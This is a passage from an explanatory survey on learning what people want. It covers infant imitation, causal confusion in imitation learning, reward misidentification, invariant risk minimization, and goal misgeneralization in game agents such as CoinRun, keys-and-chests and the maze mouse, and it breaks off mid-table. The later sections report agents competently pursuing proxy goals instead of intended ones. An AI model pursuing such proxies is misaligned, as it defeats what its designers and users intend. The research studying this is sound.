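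| Experiment | Copied when hands were free | Copied when hands were busy or covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gergely, Bekkering and Király | 9 of 13 (69%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Beisert and colleagues, original conditions | 10 of 14 (71%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Beisert and colleagues, infants used to the blanket | Not tested | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Király and colleagues, adult addressed the infant | 65% | 24% |
| Heimann and colleagues, both studies combined | 12 of 26 (46%) | 17 of 37 (46%) |

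Markus Paulus and colleagues offered a motor explanation in 2011. Infants need to put their hands on the table to bend down to the lamp. When the adult's hands were free, they were on the table too, so her action matched one the infants could perform. In one test, the adult held a ball in each hand but rested both hands on the table. Many infants copied her even though her hands were busy. Fewer did when she held her empty hands in the air. In another experiment, Paulus and colleagues mounted the lamp so that infants could reach it with their heads without leaning on the table, and the difference in copying between free and busy hands disappeared.

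Some of their evidence is less clear. In some tests a large button held the blanket closed, leaving the adult's hands free but hidden, and few infants copied her. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) object in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* that the infants may not have understood the button and may have thought her hands were busy.

Beisert and colleagues suggest that the blanket distracted the infants. When the adult wore it throughout five minutes of play beforehand, 73 per cent of infants copied the head action, although her hands were still busy. This is evidence against the efficiency explanation, because the infants had more time to notice that she couldn't use her hands. It also fits poorly with the motor explanation, since her hands weren't on the table. But a second test of distraction, with red smiley faces on the table, was inconclusive.

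Király and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 2002 study, now think that its explanation was incomplete. It treated both copying and not copying as signs of rational inference, so no result could have refuted it. They propose that infants take the demonstration as a lesson. If the adult's hands are busy, that explains why she used her head, and there is nothing more to learn from it. If her hands are free, infants conclude that using the head is part of what she is teaching. Infants who saw the adult act without looking at or speaking to them copied her about equally often in both conditions, which is consistent with this proposal. On this account, infants still assume that people act efficiently, but they use that assumption to work out which parts of an action the adult means to teach.

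Heimann and colleagues note that their adults didn't shiver or say they were cold, which may have made the reason for the blanket less obvious. The infants did remember the action, since almost half of them copied it and only 2 of 41 had tried it without a demonstration. Even so, the result makes the head-touch task weak evidence that infants infer goals from efficiency. Király and colleagues also cite many experiments that measure where infants look or what surprises them, rather than whether they imitate.

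Assuming efficiency rules out the self-defeating planner, which is probably why nobody takes that planner seriously in ordinary life. But it can also lead us to mistake the cyclist's habit for a liking for cycling, just as assuming optimality can.

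## The brake light: causal and invariance methods

A learner with a good model of how a person plans still has to know what she is responding to. Most of the learners so far received a short list of features that might matter to her. A learner that works from camera images has to find the relevant features itself, and it may pick a *spurious feature*, one that correlates with what she wants in the observed data but is not why she wants it.

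De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of two neural networks that learn to drive by copying a human driver. Both see the view through the windscreen, but the first also sees a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking usually lasts for a while, so when the light is on, the driver will probably still be braking a moment later, and the first network learns to brake when it sees the light. It matches the recordings of the human driver well but fails on the road, because it doesn't brake until the light comes on, which only happens once it brakes. The second network can't see the light, so it has to rely on what it sees in the road, such as a pedestrian, and it drives well.

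Researchers call this mistake *causal confusion* or causal misidentification, and a typical sign of it is that a network does worse when given more information. De Haan and colleagues found the same sign in a 2019 experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues that used the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One network saw the road from above, and another also saw the car's recent path. The second predicted held-out recordings better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But when it drove, it covered little more than half the distance the first did and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though both collision figures varied widely.

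### Causes and their companions

A *structural causal model* represents a situation as a graph, with an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects and a rule for how each variable depends on its causes. In the driving graph, arrows run to the driver's action from some features of the present state, including the pedestrian but not the brake light. The light and the action are still correlated because both depend on what happened a moment earlier. A pedestrian who was in the road a second ago made the driver brake, which turned on the light. The pedestrian is probably still there, so the driver keeps braking.

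Once the network is driving, its own actions control the lamp and the old correlation no longer holds. The learner therefore needs to know P(action | do(features)), what the driver would do if someone set the features by hand. For example, if someone switched the lamp on while the road was empty, she would drive on. The recordings give only P(action | features), what she did when the features happened to take those values.

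If each of n features may or may not be a cause, there are 2ⁿ possible graphs, or more than a billion for 30 features. De Haan and colleagues train a single network for all the graphs instead of a separate policy for each. The network receives the features and a list of ones and zeros, and each zero blanks out the corresponding feature. The list changes at random during training, so the network learns to act on any subset of the features.

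The learner then needs new evidence to find the right subset of features. In one version, it acts with a mixture of the policies, picks the states where they disagree most, and asks the expert what to do there. In the other, it tries policies one at a time and records each one's total reward. In both, the learner uses the results to score every feature, tries subsets of high-scoring features more often, and finally keeps the best subset.

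The researchers tested this on five simulated control tasks, adding the previous action to the learner's input to stand in for the brake light. By trying out policies, the learner identified the true causes in the two simpler tasks within tens of episodes. In two of the three Atari games, it did as well as a learner whose input had never included the previous action. Asking the expert also worked in the simpler tasks, but not in the Atari games. The method needs each feature to be a separate number. When the researchers mixed one task's features together, the score after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165.

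The more successful version has a drawback for a learner meant to serve a person, since it requires the reward that the learner is supposed to infer. Asking the expert avoids this, but it reveals only what causes her *actions*. For the habitual cyclist, the bicycle in the hall is a real cause. If someone moved it to the shed, she might take the car. A network trained to copy her should take the bicycle's location into account, but a household robot would be wrong to conclude that she wants to ride whenever the bicycle is in the hall.

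### A learned reward that passes its test

Learning a reward from comparisons doesn't prevent causal confusion. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied three simulated robots and computed the preferences from a reward function they knew. They fitted a reward to 52,326 comparisons, then trained a policy on the fitted reward.

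| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch a patient's itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In every task, the learned reward scored the bad policy above the good one, so the training algorithm was not to blame. In the feeding task, for example, the spoon approached from in front of the patient's face in nearly all the clips. The learner came to reward a smaller *signed* difference between the positions of spoon and mouth, which worked about as well in the clips as rewarding closeness. But the signed difference keeps falling below zero once the spoon has passed the mouth, so when the robot trained on this reward, it moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it.

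The held-out comparisons couldn't expose the mistake because their clips came from the same source as the training clips. Maximising the learned reward favours any high-scoring behaviour, even in states that no clip showed. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast because speed was weakly correlated with reward in the data, and spinning produced speeds far above any recorded there.

Tien and colleagues then found that irrelevant features made this worse. In the reaching task, performance fell almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant features. Removing them didn't help the feeding robot, which had used a relevant feature in the wrong way. Noisy judgements also made the problem worse, without lowering test accuracy much. In one comparison, a reward with 99.5 per cent accuracy on held-out data led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5 per cent.

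Hiding a relevant feature was especially damaging. In a version of the feeding task where preference learning had worked, success fell from 97 to 4 per cent when the learner could no longer observe the food. The robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled what was on it. A robot trained on the true reward still succeeded 99 per cent of the time without observing the food, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward, not to perform the task.

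The learner failed at the itch task even with more data, a larger network, perfect judgements and no irrelevant features. It improved greatly once the researchers gave it a ready-made signal for a successful scratch. Its inputs already contained all the information needed to compute that signal, but it had not combined them correctly.

One remedy is to choose the comparisons more carefully. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built tasks in which an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. If every clip shows the agent walking straight to the goal and stopping there, still water predicts success, and the learner may reward still water, which the agent can produce by standing still anywhere.

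The method asks the person about the clips whose rank would be most informative to the learner, and places each one in a single ordered list. In the simplest task, this raised the average return from 12.9 to 18.1, mainly because fewer runs settled on the wrong goal. The evidence is modest, with five runs per method and p-values of up to 0.1 on the tasks where the method helped. It made little difference on two of the six tasks.

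### Keeping what stays the same

Another approach looks for features whose relation to the person's approval is the same in every observed setting. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with photographs of cows and camels. If most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, a network may learn to recognise the landscape, and then fail on a cow at the beach. In one country's photographs, 80 per cent of the cows might be on grass, and in another's, 90 per cent. This difference would show that grass is an unreliable sign of a cow, but a learner that pools the photographs would lose that evidence.

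The same can happen with preferences. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who wants a robot to fetch a box large enough to store toys. In every comparison the large box is red and the small one is blue, so the robot may learn to fetch red boxes.

To see how invariance could help, suppose the robot works in two houses where colour and size vary separately. In both, the person usually approves of large boxes and disapproves of small ones, so size predicts her approval correctly 75 per cent of the time. Redness predicts it correctly 90 per cent of the time in the first house and 80 per cent in the second, so ordinary training relies mostly on redness. In a third house, judging by redness might be right only 10 per cent of the time, while judging by size would still be right 75 per cent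 of the time.

*Invariant risk minimization*, or IRM, adds a penalty for relying on features like colour. In its practical form, the learner chooses a scoring rule Φ to minimise

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_{w | w=1} Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ].

The sum runs over the settings e, and Rᵉ is the average prediction error in setting e. The number w multiplies every score and stays fixed at 1. The gradient, ∇, measures how fast the error in that setting would change if w changed slightly from 1. It is zero in every setting only if making the scores slightly stronger or weaker would not reduce the error in any of them. The weight λ sets how much a nonzero gradient counts relative to accuracy.

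Suppose we code approval as +1 and disapproval as −1, and measure error as half the average squared difference between the score and her verdict. If the robot judges by colour alone, it does best across the two houses by scoring red boxes at 0.7 and blue ones at −0.7. The gradient is then −0.07 in the first house, where the robot should trust colour more, and +0.07 in the second, where it should trust colour less. If it scores large boxes at 0.5 and small ones at −0.5, the gradient is zero in both houses. The colour rule has a total error of 0.51, against 0.75 for the size rule, so the size rule beats this colour rule only if λ is above about 24.5.

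Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on handwritten digits with the same percentages. The network had to tell low digits from high ones, and ink colour predicted the label better than the digit's shape did. Ordinary training reached 87.4 per cent accuracy in the two training settings and 17.1 per cent in a setting where the relation between colour and label was reversed. With IRM's penalty, accuracy was 70.8 per cent in training and 66.9 per cent in the reversed setting. A perfectly invariant rule would have scored 75 per cent in both.

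They also connect invariance with causation. Their theory permits interventions that change anything except how an outcome's direct causes determine its average value. Across all these interventions, the only predictor that is both invariant and accurate is one that uses just those direct causes.

### Experts as settings

Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, applied the penalty to IRL by treating each expert, or group of experts, as a separate setting. They assume that all the experts share one underlying goal and differ only in how they pursue it. In the standard version of IRL that they start from, the reward is a weighted sum of features φ, and the penalty for group e becomes

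‖Eₑ[φ] − E_r[φ]‖².

Here Eₑ[φ] is the average amount of each feature in that group's journeys, and E_r[φ] is the average for an agent following the learned reward. The difference between these averages is large for at least one group if only one group collects the feature, such as a square on its favourite route, but can be small for every group if they all collect it equally, as with arriving at the goal.

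In a small grid, three groups of experts went from the bottom left corner to the top right by different routes. The groups supplied 40, 10 and 1 journeys according to the main text, but 400, 25 and 3 according to a caption. The reward learned without the penalty mostly traced the observed paths, while the reward learned with it took account of all three routes, which should make it more useful if an obstacle blocked one of them. The researchers judged this by looking at maps of the rewards.

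They also used AIRL, the method from the maze with the moving wall, to learn rewards for five simulated robots. They then changed the mass of each robot's body and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The table gives average scores under the true reward. The smoothness penalty is a common way to stop a learned reward from changing too abruptly, and it does not use differences between experts.

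| Robot | AIRL alone | AIRL with smoothness penalty | AIRL with invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

The invariance penalty improved on plain AIRL every time, but on the walker, hopper and half-cheetah the smoothness penalty achieved most of the same gain. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty separately for each robot, and say that finding a good value automatically is still a problem. The demonstrations differed only because the researchers added random noise to an expert policy on about 30 per cent of steps. The results therefore show how well the method copes with erratic experts, but give little evidence about experts who want different things.

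An earlier experiment, in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023), addresses the question of means and ends more directly. Its simulated experts travelled to the same target through an intermediate goal that differed from expert to expert. In seven of eight comparisons, the best of four strengths of the invariance penalty beat training without a penalty, though one of those wins was very narrow. This is weak support, because picking the best of four gives the penalty an advantage. But invariance can identify a means in a design like this one, because the intermediate goals vary while the target stays the same.

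### Too few settings, or the wrong test

A learner needs more settings when more features can mislead it. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and others have a relation that varies between settings. If the observations are a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the right predictor only when the settings outnumber the varying features. With 100 varying features, it needs 101 settings. With fewer, some predictor that uses only the varying features has a lower training error than the right one.

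The result is worse for non-linear mixtures. A predictor can nearly satisfy IRM and behave almost exactly like the right one on the training data, yet go back to relying on the varying features in settings that differ enough. If those features' relation to the label is reversed there, the predictor's accuracy is close to zero. These results assume unlimited data from each setting, so collecting more examples in the same houses wouldn't help.

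Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a failure that isn't caused by having too few settings. Suppose a box's size agrees with approval 90 per cent of the time in every house. Its colour agrees 80 per cent of the time in the first house, 75 per cent in the second and 10 per cent in the third, which is left out of training. The table gives the prediction error in each house.

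| Method | First house | Second house | Third house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM as defined in theory | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM in a simplified, practical form | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The theoretical version checks whether any different use of the chosen features would improve predictions in some setting. The practical version checks only whether multiplying all the scores by one number would. A suitable blend of size and colour passes this weaker test in both houses while depending on colour more than ordinary training does. Kamath and colleagues prove that the practical version can fail in this way even with infinitely many training settings. The practical version is also fragile with limited data, because chance differences between samples can make an invariant feature appear to vary. Ovinnikov and colleagues use the practical version and suggest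 trying non-linear alternatives.

### Making the spurious feature vary

If the existing settings don't separate two features, the person can sometimes separate them herself. When someone pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop, she also moves it away from the cup beside the laptop, so the correction doesn't show which object she was worried about. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the person moves the objects instead, and the robot repeats the same motion. If she moves only the laptop, the arm's path and the cup stay the same, so neither can explain why the motion is now acceptable.

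In their simulated scene, none of the learners could single out the laptop from corrections to the arm. A learner with hand-designed measurements of the arm's position relative to each object came close to the true preference when it learned from edits to the scene. Two more flexible versions learned to avoid too wide an area. The researchers made all the corrections and edits themselves and have not yet studied how other people would use the method.

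Hwang and colleagues ask the person for a reason, such as "because the cube is larger". A language model converts the reason into a direction in the space where the learner represents each clip. The learner splits each clip's representation into a part along that direction and a part perpendicular to it, and training pushes the first part to account for the preference. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) makes a similar split for language models, to stop length and style from affecting the reward.

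The robots worked from images of two cubes, and within each task the larger cube was always the same colour. When the colours swapped, a standard learner trained only on the picking task predicted just 17 per cent of preferences correctly. Training on four tasks, two with a larger red cube and two with a larger blue one, raised this to 53 per cent without reasons, and adding reasons raised it to 96 per cent. In a version that used measurements instead of images, a learner given reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons reached 78 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for a standard learner without reasons.

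A computer generated these reasons, so they were always true. People's reasons are less reliable, as the cinema-goers' explanations for eating popcorn showed. Even an honest reason may describe only a means to something else the person wants. The person who wants the larger box plans to store toys in it, and she might not want a box at all if the toys were already in a cupboard.

### Means that never vary

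Suppose a learner watches a woman at work, at home and on holiday, and in all three settings she approves of whatever leaves her with more money. Money passes the invariance test because it causes her approval, whereas the brake light had no influence on the driver. Causal methods can remove features that merely accompany what a person wants, but a useful means is one of the reasons she approves. If it is equally useful in every setting the learner observes, neither the penalty nor more settings of the same kind will distinguish it from an end. A reward for reaching the left corridor would likewise have gone uncorrected in any number of mazes where that corridor led to the goal.

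Using different people as the settings can also remove too much. If one expert takes the coastal road because she loves the sea and the others take the motorway, the method of Ovinnikov and colleagues treats the sea as a distraction from the shared goal of arriving. That may be right for a delivery firm, but a robot serving her would drop her love of the sea, which is a terminal preference, and keep her wish for money because everyone shares it. The robot would do better to compare settings in her own life.

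To test whether the person wants money for its own sake, the learner needs to observe her in a setting where she knows money can no longer buy anything. The last hour of a holiday abroad comes close, if she is holding foreign coins that no bank at home will exchange. If she spends them all on chocolate at the airport, she probably wanted them for what they could buy.

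## Game agents that learned the wrong goal

In most of the cases so far, a learner had to infer somebody else's reward from behaviour or judgements. The video game agents in this section had an easier task, because their designers scored them with the intended reward throughout training. Some still learned to pursue something else. Researchers can give an agent more keys than there are locks to open, so that the extra keys have no use.

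Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. A trained agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues something other than the intended goal, whereas an incompetent agent gets stuck or wanders about. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why the difference matters for an agent that plans. A better model of its surroundings will help if the agent fails because it predicts badly, but if it is planning towards the wrong reward, a better model may only make it more effective at obtaining that reward.

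### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on games from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels automatically so that agents can't succeed by memorising moves. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points, for reaching the coin. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, and the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

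The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Throughout training, running right had earned the same reward as fetching the coin, so the reward had not favored one over the other.

Agents missed the coin far less often when it was placed randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, and raising that percentage reduced the misses further.

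An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it quite often, so the number of coins collected is weak evidence by itself that an agent is seeking them. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline, and it may have gained even this small advantage by avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues compared their agents with a policy that couldn't see the coin. Agents that had never encountered a misplaced coin missed it slightly less often than this policy, so they may have learned a weak attraction to it.

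### A corner and a colour

In a second game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. If the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers also trained agents with the cheese placed at random in larger regions around the corner. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. This is a little surprising, because going to the corner no longer guaranteed finding the cheese.

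Another agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line. When tested with a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same result in a simpler maze without dead ends. The training reward fitted both "yellow things" and "lines", so whether the agent was wrong depends on what its designer intended.

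By contrast, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find objects such as red crosses and found that shape generally influenced the agents' later choices more than colour did. When the reward fits more than one goal, the goal an agent pursues depends on which features its network learns most easily.

### More keys than chests

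A corner or a colour merely accompanies the reward, but in the keys-and-chests game the agent came to pursue keys, which had helped it earn the reward. The agent picks up keys and uses one to open each chest, and only opening chests earns a reward. Matthew Barnett proposed the game in 2019, and Langosco and colleagues built it by adapting another Procgen maze.

During training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so a chest was always available for the next key. In the test, there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already held.

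Suppose a test maze has eight keys and four chests. In training, each key was worth slightly less than a chest because of the delay in reaching one. In the test maze, the first four keys keep this value, but the other four are worth nothing because there are only four chests to open. An agent that had learned what keys were for would stop collecting them after four. The trained agent behaved as if every key still had its old value, much like the preference learner that stored anticipated reward as reward.

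Collecting the extra keys also delays the agent in getting to the chests. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.999, four detours of 20 steps each would reduce the present value of a chest by about 8 per cent. The loss is much greater if the agent never gets back to the chests.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys partly because keys gave more frequent signs of progress than chests did. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but left them caring more about food and love. Earlier work also found that agents with limited experience can earn more of the true reward if they train on a useful substitute for it. Pursuing keys may therefore be a good way to learn the game, as long as keys stay scarce.

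*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found a similar attraction to keys in an agent built on a language model. The agent always succeeded when it needed a key to unlock a door, but it also picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts when the key had no use. The paper conjectures that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the agent's attraction to keys came from earlier training on other material, whereas the Procgen agent's came from rewards in the game itself.

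### Shields without monsters

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines the problem as a learned program competently pursuing an undesired goal that led to good performance in training but leads to bad performance in new situations. The definition concerns behaviour, so it doesn't require the program to contain anything that represents a goal.

One of its examples, Monster Gridworld, closely resembles keys and chests. An agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster attacks it. If it has a shield, the attack destroys both the shield and the monster instead. The agent was trained in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, so shields were worth collecting. In episodes of 200 steps, the monsters eventually ran out, but the agent kept collecting shields and got fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes.

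In another example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed this partner too and lost points. Following had been a way to find the right order, and the agent kept doing it after it stopped working.

The researchers chose or designed these games to allow the failure. The examples show that an agent can learn the wrong goal when the designer's reward is correct, but not how often this happens elsewhere.

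### A wrong goal or a habit

An overtrained rat also keeps doing something that no longer benefits it. The usual devalued food test, however, could not show whether the keys-and-chests agent acts from habit. A rat in that test finds out that the pellets make it sick, but these agents receive no reward signal after training and no longer learn. If the researchers made the chests worthless, the agent would play exactly as before. So would an agent that had learned to collect only the keys it needed, and both would count as acting from habit.

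*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes two ways to adapt the test. The experimenter can change the outcome's reward in a separate phase of training or, if the agent understands language, tell it that the outcome is now worthless. For keys and chests, the separate phase could put the agent in rooms that contain only chests, with some keys already in hand, until it learns to leave the chests alone. It would then return to a maze with loose keys. An agent that collected keys only to open chests should now ignore them, while one whose goal was the keys themselves, or one that picked them up by habit, should keep collecting them. Retraining a network on chests may accidentally change how it responds to keys, so the result would need careful interpretation.

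The maze with too many keys is already a contingency test. In training, an extra key nearly always let the agent open another chest, so ΔP was close to 1. Once the agent holds enough keys for every chest, ΔP is 0. The people who pressed for coins had to discover the new rule by playing, but this agent can see all the keys and chests on the screen. It keeps collecting keys anyway, which again fits either a liking for keys or a habit.

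The agent can't be repeating a fixed series of movements, because every maze is new and it reaches the keys along paths it has never taken. But it may have a habit of heading for any key it sees. To test whether it is actually pursuing keys as a goal, an experimenter could hide them behind a kind of door that the agent had learned to open elsewhere. An agent planning to get keys should open the door, while one that only responds to the sight of a key should walk past.

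*Breaking Habits* (2025) describes a simpler failure that doesn't require a wrong goal. An agent has to fetch a key near one end of a corridor and take it to a door at the other. It always starts near the key, so it always has the key by the time it is further along. It can therefore learn to walk to the door whenever it is in that part of the corridor, without checking whether it has the key. If it then starts next to the door, it will try the door without the key. Its location has become the cue, as the bicycle in the hall did for the habitual cyclist.

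### Two parts that disagree

CoinRun provides some evidence about what determines the agent's moves. The agent was trained with PPO, which uses a *critic* to estimate how much reward is still to come and an *actor* to choose the moves. The critic's estimates guide the actor's learning, but the actor doesn't use them to choose moves after training.

Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then let the agent walk through the end wall. All 114 times it got there, it went through the wall and kept going right. If the actor had been pursuing what the critic rated highest, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it.

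The actor's behaviour therefore doesn't match the stored values that trained it. This looks more like the value-free habits of Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig than the stored averages of Daw, Niv and Dayan. The comparison is loose, though, because the actor learned its moves from reward, not just from repetition.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test for whether behaviour is directed at a goal. It compares two explanations of a path τ:

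p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

p_agt averages over reward functions R that an agent might be pursuing, and p_dev averages over simple "devices" d that respond to what is in front of them without pursuing anything. The weights η are the prior plausibility of each reward function or device. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and p_agt is greater than p_dev on average. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this definition doesn't specify how low the reward must be.

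In a small grid, the test worked as intended. Paths to the goal's old location were about 8 million times as likely under the first explanation as under the second. The test gave paths that mostly wandered at random only a 7 per cent probability of coming from an agent. But the researchers generated these paths with written rules rather than trained networks. Their devices could detect only the next square in the direction of their last move, so the alternatives didn't include a habit that responds to the whole screen, such as heading for any visible key.

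### Inside the maze network

Armstrong and Mindermann suggested examining how a poker player reaches her decisions, which is much easier to do with an artificial network than with a brain. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of the mouse agents from the cheese experiment. During its training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five region at the top right of the maze.

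The researchers first watched the agent in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. It reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so it hadn't just replaced one goal with the other. Three distances between the cheese, the corner and the point where the routes split predicted its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for walking distance. An agent weighing up effort should respond to walking distance instead, so this suggests that the sight of nearby cheese triggered the pursuit.

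The researchers then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a grid of numbers laid out like the maze, and eleven of them appeared to track the cheese. To check this, the researchers replaced the numbers in those eleven channels with those from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the junction in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

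They could also redirect the agent without retraining it. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, in a single channel, often sent the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. The mouse was harder to steer to places far from its usual route to the corner.

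These interventions show that the network represents where the cheese is and uses this information to choose a route. An agent following a memorised series of turns would not respond this way. But what the mouse pursues depends on what happens to be nearby, as a habit depends on its cues, so it is much less flexible about when to pursue the cheese than about how to reach it.

### Old goals that outlast their reward

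Brown and Young studied how such preferences build up when an agent trains for one goal and then for another. Their 108 main agents learned to find one coloured shape, or two in succession. The researchers then offered them pairs of objects, including unfamiliar colours and shapes. The reward had never specified how to choose between two objects, but the agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. In about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often.

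Features of the first goal kept some of their appeal after the second stage of training, even if the second goal lacked them. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's score is the sum of its features' scores. Training raises the scores of the goal's features until they add up to a certain total.

In a simplified version, let that total be 4 and let every feature start at 0 and learn equally fast. Training on a red cross gives 2 to red and 2 to crosses. The agent then trains on a red ring, which already scores 2 for being red. Training splits the missing 2 equally between red and rings, so red rises to 3 and rings to 1, while crosses stay at 2. Offered a blue cross and a blue ring, the agent prefers the cross by odds of about 2.7 to 1, although its latest training rewarded rings. If it had trained only on the red ring, it would prefer the ring.

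The leftover score for crosses resembles an overtrained rat's stored value, because both reflect what used to be rewarded. The full model allows some features to be learned faster than others and training on one feature to affect another. It predicted agents' choices well, but a version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with one type of network and one training algorithm.

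### Why rare levels get ignored

Placing the coin at random in a few CoinRun levels helped because the proxy failed in those levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when such levels are even rarer. It calls a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, and *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy scores more than C below the best possible score on the true goal. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the levels the agent meets afterwards.

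Suppose α is 1 per cent, so the cheese is in the corner in 99 of every 100 mazes and somewhere else in the other one. Finding the cheese earns a reward of 1, and we can ignore discounting.

| Policy | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere | Average in training | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |

Standard training is designed to maximise average reward. A perfect training process would still find the first policy, because its average is 1 and the second policy's is 0.99. But real training is imperfect, and if it accepts any policy within 0.02 of the best average, it could accept the second. That policy earns nothing when the cheese is always elsewhere.

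*Regret* here is the gap between what a policy earns in a level and the most that any policy could earn there:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where θ is the level and V is the expected return under the true goal. *Minimax regret* training imagines an adversary who chooses the levels to make this gap as large as possible, and looks for the policy that keeps the gap smallest. Against an agent that goes to the corner, the adversary would choose only mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The regret would be 1, far above the tolerance of 0.02, however rare those mazes were in the original training set.

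Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove both halves of this argument. If α is no larger than the tolerance ε, some policy within ε of the best average in training pursues the proxy perfectly afterwards and falls more than βC short on the true goal. But any policy within ε of the smallest worst-case regret stays within ε of the best possible return afterwards. The second proof relies on the agent seeing which level it is in, so that one policy can act optimally in every level and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. The adversary could have chosen any of the levels the agent meets later, so they can't produce more regret than the adversary did.

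Maximising the worst-case return would not be enough. If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in some mazes, every policy earns nothing there, so an adversary trying to minimise the return could keep choosing those mazes. The regret in them is zero, because no policy could have done better.

### Training against an adversary

The researchers tested the idea in three grid games. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried training with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels. Ordinary training drew levels at random. The simpler adversary stored levels in which the agent's regret seemed high and trained the agent on them. A more advanced adversary, ACCEL, also made small edits to stored levels to produce similar ones.

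Both adversaries require the best possible score in each level. In one version, a program calculated it exactly, while in the other, the adversary used the highest score the agent had achieved in that level.

| Game and proxy | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed | Result with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually in a corner; go to the corner | About 10% | Every version succeeded at 1%, and some below that |
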